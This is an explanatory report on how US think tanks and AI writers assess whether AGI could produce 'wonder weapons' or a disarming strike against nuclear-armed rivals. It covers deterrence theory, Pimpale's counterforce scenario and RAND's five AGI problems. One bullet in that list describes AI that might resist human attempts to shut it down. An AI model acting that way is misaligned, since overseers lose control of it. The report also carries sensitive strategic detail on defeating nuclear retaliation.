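# How US think tanks assess AGI "wonder weapons" and dominance over nuclear powers

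## Nuclear retaliation, AGI and the think tanks that study them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Since early 2025, researchers at US policy institutes have debated what would happen to the balance of military power if one state, in most scenarios the United States or China, built it first. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned that AGI might bring a "decisive wonder weapon", a capability that emerges suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. That advantage would be hardest to gain over a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

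Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the agreements that limited the largest arsenals are lapsing. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026 and that the two governments did not replace it. China is enlarging its nuclear forces, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its own.

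### How a state keeps the ability to retaliate

Two states with nuclear weapons deter each other from a large nuclear attack if each expects devastating retaliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates this doctrine, mutual assured destruction, to the late 1950s and says it requires each side's weapons to be able to survive the other's first strike. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack has a second-strike capability. Nuclear survivability refers to how much of a state's arsenal, and of the means to order its use, would survive an attack.

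States protect their weapons mainly by where they put them.

Silos are underground shafts, capped with steel and concrete, that each hold one long-range missile. Satellites can see them, so they depend on hardness and number for protection. An attacker has to use at least one accurate warhead on every silo. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and crews can launch from a silo in minutes, before the incoming warheads land. But leaders may have to decide on nuclear war within that half hour, based on a warning that could be false.

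Mobile launchers and bombers survive an attack by moving. A road-mobile launcher is a truck that carries a missile. In a crisis, it leaves its garrison for forests, tunnels or back roads. A bomber can take off on warning, and its government can call it back. Both are much easier to hit on an ordinary day, when most sit at known bases.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. A nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine can stay underwater for months, and seawater blocks most signals that would reveal it, except sound. Seawater also blocks most radio signals, which makes it hard to send the submarine orders. Submarine fleets are small, so an attacker who caught a few boats in port or tracked a few at sea could destroy a large share of the force.

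Russia and China use all of these methods. The United States uses all except road-mobile launchers, and keeps its land-based long-range missiles in silos. An attacker therefore has to solve several unrelated problems within the same hour or so.

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack are useful only if someone can order their use. Leaders order or withhold a launch through nuclear command and control, a system of sensors, communications and procedures. This system is also a target, and governments prepare for losing it. Each British prime minister, for example, writes sealed letters for submarine commanders to open if they lose contact with London.

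A counterforce attack targets a rival's military forces, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. If it destroys or disables nearly all of the rival's means of retaliation, it is called a splendid first strike. Such a strike requires very high reliability. Suppose a state has 100 weapons, each in a different place, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying any one of them. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per weapon, it rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city.

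In practice, attempts to destroy weapons are not independent, which can help or hurt the attacker. If the attacker makes one mistake about decoys, a whole class of weapons could survive, but a single advance in tracking submarines could expose the whole fleet at once. Much of the argument about AGI concerns this kind of advance.

### Why a weak state can deter a strong one

North Korea is the standard example of a weak state protected by nuclear weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon notes how small North Korea is. South Korea has more than twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China roughly 50 times as many, and the North's economy is tiny beside any of theirs. Before 1945, a state in that position would have needed one great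 power as an ally to survive a determined attack by another. Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion without an ally.

The reason, which Fearon takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling, is more the order of events than the size of the explosion. In earlier wars an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do the most damage to the enemy's cities, and the side with more soldiers, factories and money could usually prevent that. A nuclear missile can destroy a city before the army defending it has been defeated. The United States could defeat North Korea's army and still lose cities of its own or its allies', so having thousands more warheads does not make an invasion safe. Fearon adds that those warheads have not enabled Washington to make the Kim government give up its weapons program either. In late 2026 Perry World House still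 found no sign that North Korea wanted to slow its work on delivery systems.

The argument from North Korea holds only if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to make retaliation a serious prospect. The example is also flawed because, as Fearon acknowledges in a footnote, the North can hit Seoul with conventional missiles, so some of the caution other countries show toward it may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

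Nuclear weapons that deter an invasion do not deter every attack. In May 2025, during a conflict that lasted a few days, India launched airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, though both states have nuclear weapons. A state with better conventional forces can win limited fights against a nuclear power, particularly over territory that the other side values less than its own survival, but this is far short of dominance.

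### What dominance would require

Strategic dominance is the ability of one state to impose its will on its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, without suffering unacceptable harm. To dominate a nuclear power, a state must either remove the rival's ability to retaliate, by destroying its weapons or cutting them off from orders, or intercept the retaliatory strike in flight. Fearon similarly describes the requirement as a disarming strike or a perfect or close-to-perfect defense.

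A first strike and missile defenses can work together. If a first strike destroyed 90 of a rival's 100 warheads and the rival launched the other ten, missile defenses that stopped nine would let one through. This is one reason rivals watch missile defense projects such as the Golden Dome, which President Trump announced in January 2025, even when nobody expects the defenses to stop a full attack. A country relying on missile defenses would also have to deal with weapons that arrive by other means, such as a ship or a smuggler's truck.

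A lead in conventional arms or economic output does not by itself remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AGI doubled a country's growth rate or gave its army unbeatable drones, a rival with surviving nuclear missiles could still destroy its cities. The lead affects the nuclear balance only if it can be used against the nuclear forces themselves. This is a more practical worry where nuclear and conventional missions share bases, sensors or communications, which analysts call entanglement.

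The definition also depends on a political judgment, because no fixed amount of damage counts as "unacceptable harm." A government that would give up its aims to avoid losing one city needs an almost flawless strike or defense, while one prepared to lose several cities can accept a much less effective one. Advances in AI do not determine which kind of government holds power in a crisis.

### What the authors mean by AGI

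The think tanks all use the term AGI but agree on little about what it means. Superintelligence usually means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, although Fearon calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" more of a placeholder than a definition.

Even within RAND, definitions of AGI vary. Mitre told the Senate that AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. RAND Europe (2025) limited the scope to "most economically useful cognitive work", while RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) extended it to equivalence with humans "across most, if not all, domains". Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, described AGI on a podcast, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), as also being able to improve itself with little human involvement, which the other definitions don't mention. He added that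 he and his co-author were not "particularly wedded" to any specific definition.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) defines AGI much as Mitre does, as human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. It assumes that such a system exists or is about to, and does not address whether that will happen. The memo published as SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) instead divides AGI into levels. It said in January 2025 that the next level was expected that year, which implies that AGI had already begun to arrive.

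Fearon uses the term AGI most broadly, for everything from existing language models to superintelligence, because people have claimed that each would bring a military revolution and he wants his reply to cover the whole range. The editors of the volume he wrote for did not ask contributors to use a common definition. Two authors who disagree about how AGI would affect nuclear deterrence may therefore be talking about different systems, and a prediction that fails for a strong language model could still hold for a system that redesigns itself.

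### The four institutions

RAND is a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California. It grew out of a project that the US Army Air Forces set up with the Douglas Aircraft Company at the end of the Second World War, and it became independent in 1948. In the 1950s its analysts, above all Albert Wohlstetter, worked out much of the theory of forces that could survive a first strike. Matan Chorev, who heads RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, refers to that history in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, recalling a time when the implications of nuclear weapons were still unclear. The division's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, directed by Joel Predd, does most of the work on AGI and has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders and academics. In a RAND interview, *Artificial General Intelligence and National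 Security* (2025), Mitre, Predd's co-author on the paper behind the Senate testimony, said they had in mind technologists who were out of their depth on national security and security officials who had not kept up with the technology.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, both former Pentagon officials, founded in 2007. It writes mainly for US officials and legislators and for allied governments. Its programs collaborate on research about AI and great-power rivalry. For example, staff from the Indo-Pacific, transatlantic and technology programs worked together on its 2025 report about AI and nuclear weapons.

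The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, was founded at Georgetown University in 1962 by David Abshire and Arleigh Burke, a retired admiral, and later separated from the university. Its readers are in Congress, the executive branch and the armed forces. The two CSIS teams relevant here have written mainly about existing AI. The Project on Nuclear Issues trains younger specialists and publishes their papers. The Futures Lab runs war games, including the crisis simulations in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, for which it recruited players with at least ten years of national security experience.

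The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is the youngest of the four and the most openly devoted to winning a competition with China. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, started it in 2021 after chairing a commission on AI and national security that Congress had created. Its model was a 1950s project in which Henry Kissinger gathered experts from business, the military and universities to write reports on national policy (AI Today, 2025). SCSP often addresses the president directly. It wrote its AGI memo for Donald Trump's transition team, and PJ Maykish, a senior adviser at SCSP, argued for the memo in the SCSP podcast episode *AGI with PJ Maykish*.

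A signed think tank paper normally represents the views of the people who signed it. Mitre stated in a footnote to his testimony that his opinions were his alone and did not represent RAND or its sponsors. CNAS and CSIS say that they take no institutional positions on policy. Institutions do decide what to commission and publish, and how strictly to review it. RAND peer-reviews its research reports, but it lightly edited the chapters by Fearon and his fellow contributors and presented them essentially as submitted. RAND could therefore publish Mitre and Predd's warning about wonder weapons in February 2025 and, seven months later, Fearon's argument that such weapons were not likely enough to justify an arms race, without adopting either as its own view. SCSP's memo, by contrast, was unsigned and appeared under the organization's name.

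SCSP's memo of January 2025 and the CSIS crisis simulations, which appeared in 2024, predate the main run of texts:

- February 2025: Mitre and Predd's paper for RAND, from which Mitre drew his testimony of March 25.
- February 13, 2025: *Averting AI Armageddon*, by CNAS (2025), on AI and the nuclear forces of the United States, China and Russia.
- August 4, 2025: RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025).
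- September 24, 2025: the volume by Kreps and colleagues, a joint project of RAND and Perry World House.
- October 20, 2025: the RAND paper on the game Tsunami.
- December 2025: the RAND Europe report, written with the Centre for Future Generations, and a volume of papers by young nuclear specialists from CSIS (2025).
- April 27, 2026: Frelinger and Mueller (2026), *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, from RAND.
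- June 1, 2026: Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory paper from RAND.
- August 27, 2026: *Superpowers and AGI*, from CNAS.
- By mid-October 2026: RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon.

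## The claim from AI writers that a large lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

Before RAND and CNAS published on AGI, writers close to the AI industry were already arguing that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the claim most boldly in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he put online in June 2024. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more hedged version of it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the founder of SCSP, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In June 2026 Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explained in more detail how an AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. The magazine AI Frontiers published his article, and the foundation, which is a think tank, posted it as commentary.

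These writers all expect a lead in AI research to become a lead in weapons, and think a large enough lead in weapons could threaten a rival's nuclear forces. They differ on how capable the AI would have to be and how likely this outcome is.

### From automated research to a military lead

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with AI that can do AI research. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that this job is easier to automate than most because researchers read papers, write code and run experiments entirely on computers. He thought AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. He estimated that companies would by then own enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory when he was writing. These AI researchers could soon work at ten times human speed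 or more.

Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Better algorithms had been making AI systems roughly three times more efficient each year, which compounds to a gain of about 100,000-fold over ten years. He considers this estimate conservative because it assumes that about a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold.

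The objection to this step that Aschenbrenner takes most seriously is that researchers need computing power for their experiments, and adding researchers does not add chips. He replies that automated researchers could use the same chips at least ten times more effectively by avoiding bugs, testing ideas at small scale and predicting which experiments are worth running. Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. He answers with what he calls napkin math. Algorithms had improved about 100-fold in four years while a leading laboratory's research staff had grown perhaps tenfold, so progress did not seem to require ever larger increases in effort. He concedes that the last parts of a researcher's job may be hard to automate and could add a couple of years, but says this would still bring superintelligence by the end of the decade.

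There is much less argument for the step from superintelligence to weapons. Aschenbrenner expects billions of superintelligent agents to compress a century of research and development into less than a decade in every field, including military technology. Weapons also need testing, factories and crews who can use them. He expects robots to do much of the physical work after a delay of at most a few years, because he thinks the remaining obstacles in robotics are mainly software problems.

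*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the value of a large technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses. A US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner reasons that if superintelligence compresses ten years of military progress into one, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's. The war supports the claim that a technological lead can defeat a large conventional army, but it cannot show what happens when the losing side has nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none.

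*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, also describes AI that automates its own research as a path to what it calls a strategic monopoly, in which one state alone holds decisive power. It suggests that the only state with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner uses the same conquest, in which Hernán Cortés and about 500 Spaniards defeated an empire of several million, to argue that whoever controls superintelligence might even be able to overthrow the US government. The comparison illustrates how large the gap might be, but it is not evidence that AI would create one. It also simplifies the history, since smallpox killed many of the Aztecs and thousands of Indigenous soldiers fought on Cortés's side, though Aschenbrenner does credit the Spaniards' diplomatic cunning as well as their technology.

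### From a military lead to a rival's nuclear forces

Aschenbrenner next extends the claim to states with nuclear weapons. It "seems likely", he writes, that superintelligence would give its owner enough of an advantage to destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent preemptively. He suggests several ways this could happen:

- Better sensors and analysis could locate mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines.
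- Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines, find the nuclear forces and sabotage them.
- Better missile defenses could stop what was left, particularly if automated factories built thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.
- Some technology that nobody has yet conceived could, for example, deactivate all the weapons remotely.

If these worked, they would meet the requirements for strategic dominance. Aschenbrenner says the leader could obliterate a rival's military power without taking significant casualties. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

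He asserts most of this list without arguing for it. He gives each item a sentence or two at most, and does not explain how a sensor could find a submarine that today's sensors miss. For missile defense he cites a precedent, Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which he says the defenders intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. Even at that rate, three missiles would have got through, which would have been far more serious if they had carried nuclear warheads.

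Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he doesn't think a decisive advantage requires "godlike" advances. His argument that a large lead could defeat deterrence depends on superintelligence speeding up the design and production of weapons about as much as he expects automation to speed up AI research. It also depends on the leader keeping its lead, and he warns that China could steal the algorithms, or a finished system, from poorly guarded American laboratories.

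Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim less than Aschenbrenner. They write that superintelligence "could conceivably" deliver a superweapon if its creators can control it, which is much weaker than his "seems likely". The ways around deterrence that they suggest overlap with his. Hendrycks described two of them to The Washington Times (2025), prefacing them with "maybe": a new kind of missile defense that would remove a rival's second strike, and "transparent oceans" in which a state could find nuclear submarines.

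*Superintelligence Strategy* gives examples of what a superweapon might do but no design for one. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a scheme in which states deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The scheme can work if governments merely fear that a rival's superintelligence would defeat their nuclear forces. The paper's claim about dominance, however, depends on one state having superintelligence while its rivals do not, and on that state being able to control it.

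### A disarming strike without superintelligence

Pimpale's argument does not depend on superintelligence. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer essay behind his article, he assumes AI that can do almost all low-expertise office work and most programming, works around the clock and coordinates easily with copies of itself. He also relies on technologies that engineers already understand. He argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach because nobody could afford it at the scale required.

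He lists six conditions an attacker would have to meet at once. It must keep the rival from launching on warning, destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks the most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, before the rival has dispersed its forces. The attacker would have to find only the handful of submarines at sea, then hit everything else before the rival could respond.

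Pimpale proposes finding the submarines with large constellations of satellites. Some would use radar to look for the faint wake that a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Others would use lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light. He says lidar could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters in clear weather. The satellites would detect a submarine only from time to time, so underwater drones would have to follow it. The radar satellites could also search for mobile launchers that had left their garrisons.

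An attacker would have to destroy the rival's land-based forces before its leaders could order a launch. Missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could travel 2,000 kilometers in about 10 minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders need more than 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response. Cyberattacks on warning systems, or an attack on the leaders themselves, could delay the response further. He argues that accurate missiles could destroy the silos, citing a secret 1983 US study indicating that, under generous assumptions, the then-new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Missiles that landed within a few meters of their targets could carry much smaller warheads, which he estimates could cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He thinks leaders would find such a strike easier to contemplate.

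Some weapons would probably survive, so Pimpale thinks the scheme depends on missile defense. He regards current defenses as grossly inadequate. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would give about a 96 percent chance of stopping it, if the interceptors succeed or fail independently, but would use up all 44 on 11 warheads. He proposes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

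### Why a lead in AI would make the strike affordable

Pimpale argues from the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralize each dollar of the other side's weapons. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender spends $10 for every dollar its rival spends on missiles and loses the competition. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would spend ten cents per dollar. A state launching a first strike could then afford enough interceptors to stop the retaliation.

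The interceptor in the example becomes 100 times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts in his article that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, so neither side would have a cost advantage. In his longer essay, he writes of "orders of magnitude", which is closer to what the example requires.

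His evidence comes mainly from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 to 22 percent. He thinks AI could do most of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the cost of making and launching the product, including welding, assembly and materials as well as engineering.

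If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies' total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three, because they would still have to make and launch the rockets. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

Pimpale answers that much of the cost of production comes from earlier mental work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over few units. Defense products cost even more because of paperwork and because contractors need staff with security clearances. He gives figures only for the star tracker, so his argument depends on whether design and testing also make up most of the price of engines, fuel tanks and warheads.

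He also has to assume that AI will become good at engineering. He points out that AI has improved at similar rates across different kinds of task, and that AI companies have begun training systems on electrical engineering. In the longer essay he calls automated hardware design "more speculative" because current AI is poor at reasoning about physical objects, though he expects companies to fix this once collecting the data is profitable. He also accepts that there is a limit to how fast people can run physical experiments, however capable AI becomes.

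### The time a leader would need

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence around 2028 or 2029 and thought it would leave other militaries "hopelessly outclassed" within years. Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to break out of mutual deterrence, though he does not say how large the lead must be. He believes that only the United States and China could attempt it and is unsure which would be ahead.

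During those years the rival could build more silos, submarines and mobile launchers, and keep them on higher alert. It could also try to sabotage the leader's AI, or propose a treaty. Pimpale thinks building more weapons would help only in the short term, because each new silo might cost the rival more to build than it would cost the leader to defeat. Sabotage would have to come before the leader had trained its most capable systems. He sees little reason for a winning state to sign a treaty that helped only its rival.

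The leader would also have to decide whether to hide its work. Pimpale suggests that it could disguise orbital weapons as something like a data center in space, though this would violate the Outer Space Treaty and spies might discover it. If it built openly, the rival might give in without a war, but would also have time to develop countermeasures. Pimpale grants that the ability to survive a strike and retaliate is usually much easier to maintain than a defense against retaliation. He still expects the leader to prevail, because better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce the next one.

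His conclusion depends on this premise, and he gives a reason for it but does not estimate how fast either side could adapt. He describes the whole analysis as qualitative, since much of the information a calculation would need is classified, and he assesses only whether a strike is technically feasible. He largely leaves out the other nuclear states, although he notes that a state attacking a NATO member might have to disarm Britain and France at the same time.

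## RAND: wonder weapons as a possibility to plan for

Aschenbrenner and Pimpale tried to work out whether AI could defeat a nuclear power. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND had a different aim in their paper of February 2025, which was to give US officials something to plan with while nobody knows what AGI will be able to do. They set out five problems that AGI might create for national security, and Mitre presented the same five to a Senate subcommittee in March:

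- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly produce a weapon that gives its first owner a decisive military advantage.
- Systemic shifts: AGI might change what makes countries powerful, to the benefit of those that use it best.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach people without specialist training through the steps of making dangerous weapons, such as malicious software.
- Artificial entities: AGI might act independently enough to count as an actor in world affairs, and might resist human attempts to turn it off.
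- Instability: the race to build AGI might lead to war, through arms buildups or miscalculation.

Mitre presented all five as possibilities, using "might" for the effects of AGI in four of them and "could" for the effects of pursuing it in the fifth. He told the senators that the pace of progress and the shape of the world after AGI were uncertain and hotly debated. He argued only that AGI was plausible enough, and its consequences large enough, for the government to start planning.

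Mitre illustrated this with a thought experiment in which, within a few years, a leading AI laboratory announces that its next model can do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He asked what the US government would do. He thought such a model could seriously disrupt the balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace, and his main example of a wonder weapon also comes from cyberspace.

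### What counts as a wonder weapon

Mitre does not define the term formally. He does not say against whom a wonder weapon must be decisive, or for how long.

He expects fairly modest effects. He says a wonder weapon could disrupt the military balance in "key theaters" (regions where armed forces would fight, such as the western Pacific), create proliferation risks and speed up the technological race. Such a weapon could change who would win a war over Taiwan and still fall far short of strategic dominance. The proliferation risk also suggests that the advantage might not last, since others could steal or copy the weapon.

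In the February paper, Mitre and Predd give other examples. AGI might simulate wars accurately enough to greatly improve military planning, or develop autonomous weapons that dominate the battlefield. It might also take away a country's existing advantage with what they call fog-of-war machines, which would make information about the battlefield untrustworthy.

None of these examples is an attack on nuclear forces. Better planning and autonomous weapons would mostly help a country win conventional battles. Fog-of-war machines could help protect a nuclear arsenal, because an attacker hunting for mobile launchers needs reliable sensor data, but they could also make the arsenal more dangerous if they fed false information to the systems that warn a government of incoming missiles.

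Mitre and Predd also explain why they don't forecast any of these weapons. After German scientists split the uranium atom in 1938, physicists could see a route to a bomb, and Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt describing it. The US government knew roughly what the Manhattan Project was meant to build. Mitre and Predd say AI has had no comparable moment, because no discovery has revealed a clear technical route from today's models to a wonder weapon. They are replying directly to people who want a Manhattan Project for AGI.

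It may also be hard to tell when AGI has arrived. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable" and expect AI to transform armies and economies whether or not companies have crossed it. If they are right, a government can't wait for an obvious signal before it starts to prepare, and it can't be sure whether a rival has already reached AGI.

### The cyberstrike example

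The only wonder weapon Mitre described to the Senate was a cyber capability. It would find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's defenses so well that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike."

The wording comes from nuclear strategy. Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND in the 1950s, wrote about a "splendid first strike." In Mitre's version, both the attack and the retaliation are in cyberspace. A country that suffered such an attack would be unable to hack back, but its submarines, missiles and bombers could still be ready for use.

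His written testimony does not mention any threat to those forces. He refers to nuclear weapons by name once, when he says that competition over AGI might resemble the nuclear arms race. He also refers once to weapons of mass destruction, when he discusses what nonexperts might try to build. He was addressing a subcommittee on cybersecurity, which may explain his choice of example, but not why the other examples in the longer paper also do not involve nuclear forces.

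In his video summary of the testimony, Mitre stops at the words "splendid first cyber strike" and leaves out the kind of retaliation that it would prevent. Someone who saw only the video could easily think he meant a disarming strike in the nuclear sense. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the complete sentence in its report on the hearing.

Even a strike limited to cyberspace would be very difficult. The attacker would have to find every network from which the rival's hackers could operate, including computers they had secretly taken over in other countries, and disable them all at about the same time. The rival might also have already planted malicious code in the attacker's power grid or telephone system, set to run if contact was lost. But an attacker might accept worse odds than in a nuclear strike, because one surviving team of hackers can do far less harm than one surviving warhead.

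Past cyberattacks give some reason for doubt. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved tactical results and fallen short of the strategic effects people expected. He says that the shortage of human experts has been the biggest constraint and that AI will ease it, which supports the thought experiment about a million programmers. But he also identifies three characteristics that have kept cyber operations tactical and expects AI to change them unequally, so more expertise may not be enough.

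A cyber wonder weapon would affect nuclear deterrence if it could also break into nuclear command and control or early-warning systems, though Mitre doesn't claim that it could. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists commonly proposed wonder weapons, including a fully disarming cyberattack and an AGI that reveals the location of an adversary's nuclear arsenal. It presents these as speculation and adds that, almost by definition, nobody can predict exactly what a wonder weapon would look like.

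A country could also retaliate with nuclear weapons after a cyberattack that left its nuclear forces intact. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the US government said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to certain non-nuclear attacks, including those on infrastructure or nuclear command and control. A rival with surviving missiles could make a similar threat. Mitre's testimony therefore only weakly supports the claim that AGI could give one country dominance over a nuclear power. It supports the narrower claim that a country might suddenly gain a large advantage in one kind of warfare.

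### Why adoption may matter more than invention

Mitre's discussion of systemic shifts gives a reason to doubt that being first will matter so much. He says that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first, citing Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz, a political scientist who directs Perry World House, later worked with Mitre, Predd and two others to edit the series in which Kreps and colleagues appeared.

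Horowitz argues that a country's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on the innovation's cost and on how much the armed forces have to reorganize to use it. Established powers can usually afford expensive weapons but often find it harder to retrain officers and change how units fight. When an innovation requires such changes, countries with more flexible armed forces can overtake the inventor.

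Aircraft carriers are one of his cases. Britain built the first carriers with full-length flight decks at the end of the First World War, but the United States and Japan did more to develop the large groups of carrier aircraft that dominated the Pacific War. Besides knowing how to build the ships, a navy needed pilots, suitable aircraft and admirals willing to rely on carriers more than on battleships.

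Mitre applies the same idea to AGI. He says it could change several basic features of military competition as the United States, its allies and its rivals all gain access to it. It could affect whether forces can hide from those trying to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether centralized or decentralized command works better.

The contest between hiders and finders matters most for nuclear forces, since submarines and mobile launchers survive by hiding. Mitre does not make this connection in his testimony. If AI improved submarine detection over ten years, rivals would probably notice and could respond with quieter boats, more boats or other kinds of weapons. A wonder weapon would be dangerous because it might leave them no time to respond.

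A wonder weapon is more plausible the less its owner has to build and reorganize to use it, because an early breakthrough then counts for more. A cyber capability is a good candidate because its owner can run many copies of the software without new factories or bases, and a small team could use it. Autonomous weapons are a weaker candidate because somebody has to manufacture, transport and repair them, and commanders have to learn how to use them.

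A supporter of Aschenbrenner could answer that Horowitz studied innovations that people had to adopt without AGI's help. AGI might do much of this work, for example by redesigning supply systems or writing training programs. It could also help a rival that had AGI catch up in the same way. Horowitz's cases predate AGI, so they can't settle the matter. Mitre does not say how much weight to give the wonder weapon relative to the slower shift.

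### Planning without probabilities

Mitre told the senators that the five problems could serve as a "rubric" for judging how the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy deals with AGI. An official can check a proposal against each of the five to see which it ignores. For example, a plan to race ahead of China addresses the risk that China might get a wonder weapon first, but may do nothing about AI that escapes human control.

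The framework also helps expose conflicts between goals. At a talk in June 2025, Mitre stressed that reducing one of the risks could worsen another. The faster a country races toward a wonder weapon, the more it may alarm its rivals and the less time it has to make its systems safe. Spreading AI quickly through the economy and the armed forces helps a country benefit from a systemic shift but also gives more people access to dangerous knowledge.

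Mitre lists possibilities without giving their probabilities, so a government can't tell from the list which to worry about most. A small difference in probability can change which decision is right.

Suppose that losing the race for a real wonder weapon would be 20 times as harmful as the extra accidents and tension that racing causes, and that racing would certainly prevent that loss. Racing is then worthwhile if there is more than a 5 percent chance that such a weapon is achievable. Two officials who agree with everything in Mitre's testimony could still disagree about racing, because one who thinks the chance is 1 percent should hold back and one who thinks it is 10 percent should race.

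People make this judgment even when no one states the numbers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive government response. Frelinger and Mueller later developed a strategy meant to reduce the danger of that belief, while Fearon rejected the wonder weapon as a basis for policy.

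RAND defends planning for wonder weapons as a possibility on the grounds that nobody has reliable probabilities to offer. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises national security leaders to be ready to change their plans, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects, because events could force decisions on them within the decade. Some preparations make sense across a wide range of probabilities. Better security at AI laboratories would make it harder for a rival to steal a wonder weapon and for criminals to steal a model that could help them build dangerous software. Mitre's proposal that the government learn what current systems can do is also useful whether AGI arrives in two years or twenty.

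This answer works for measures that are cheap or that help with several problems at once. It helps much less when measures conflict, as they do over how fast to race. Officials then have to decide how likely a wonder weapon is, and the list gives them no way to do that.

In the video, Mitre says the government should experiment with AI in military settings and look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon." He also wants plans ready in case China gets ahead through a technological surprise. Looking for such weapons would help Washington understand the danger, but it may also add to the tension Mitre warns about, because Beijing might reasonably see the search as an attempt to build one.

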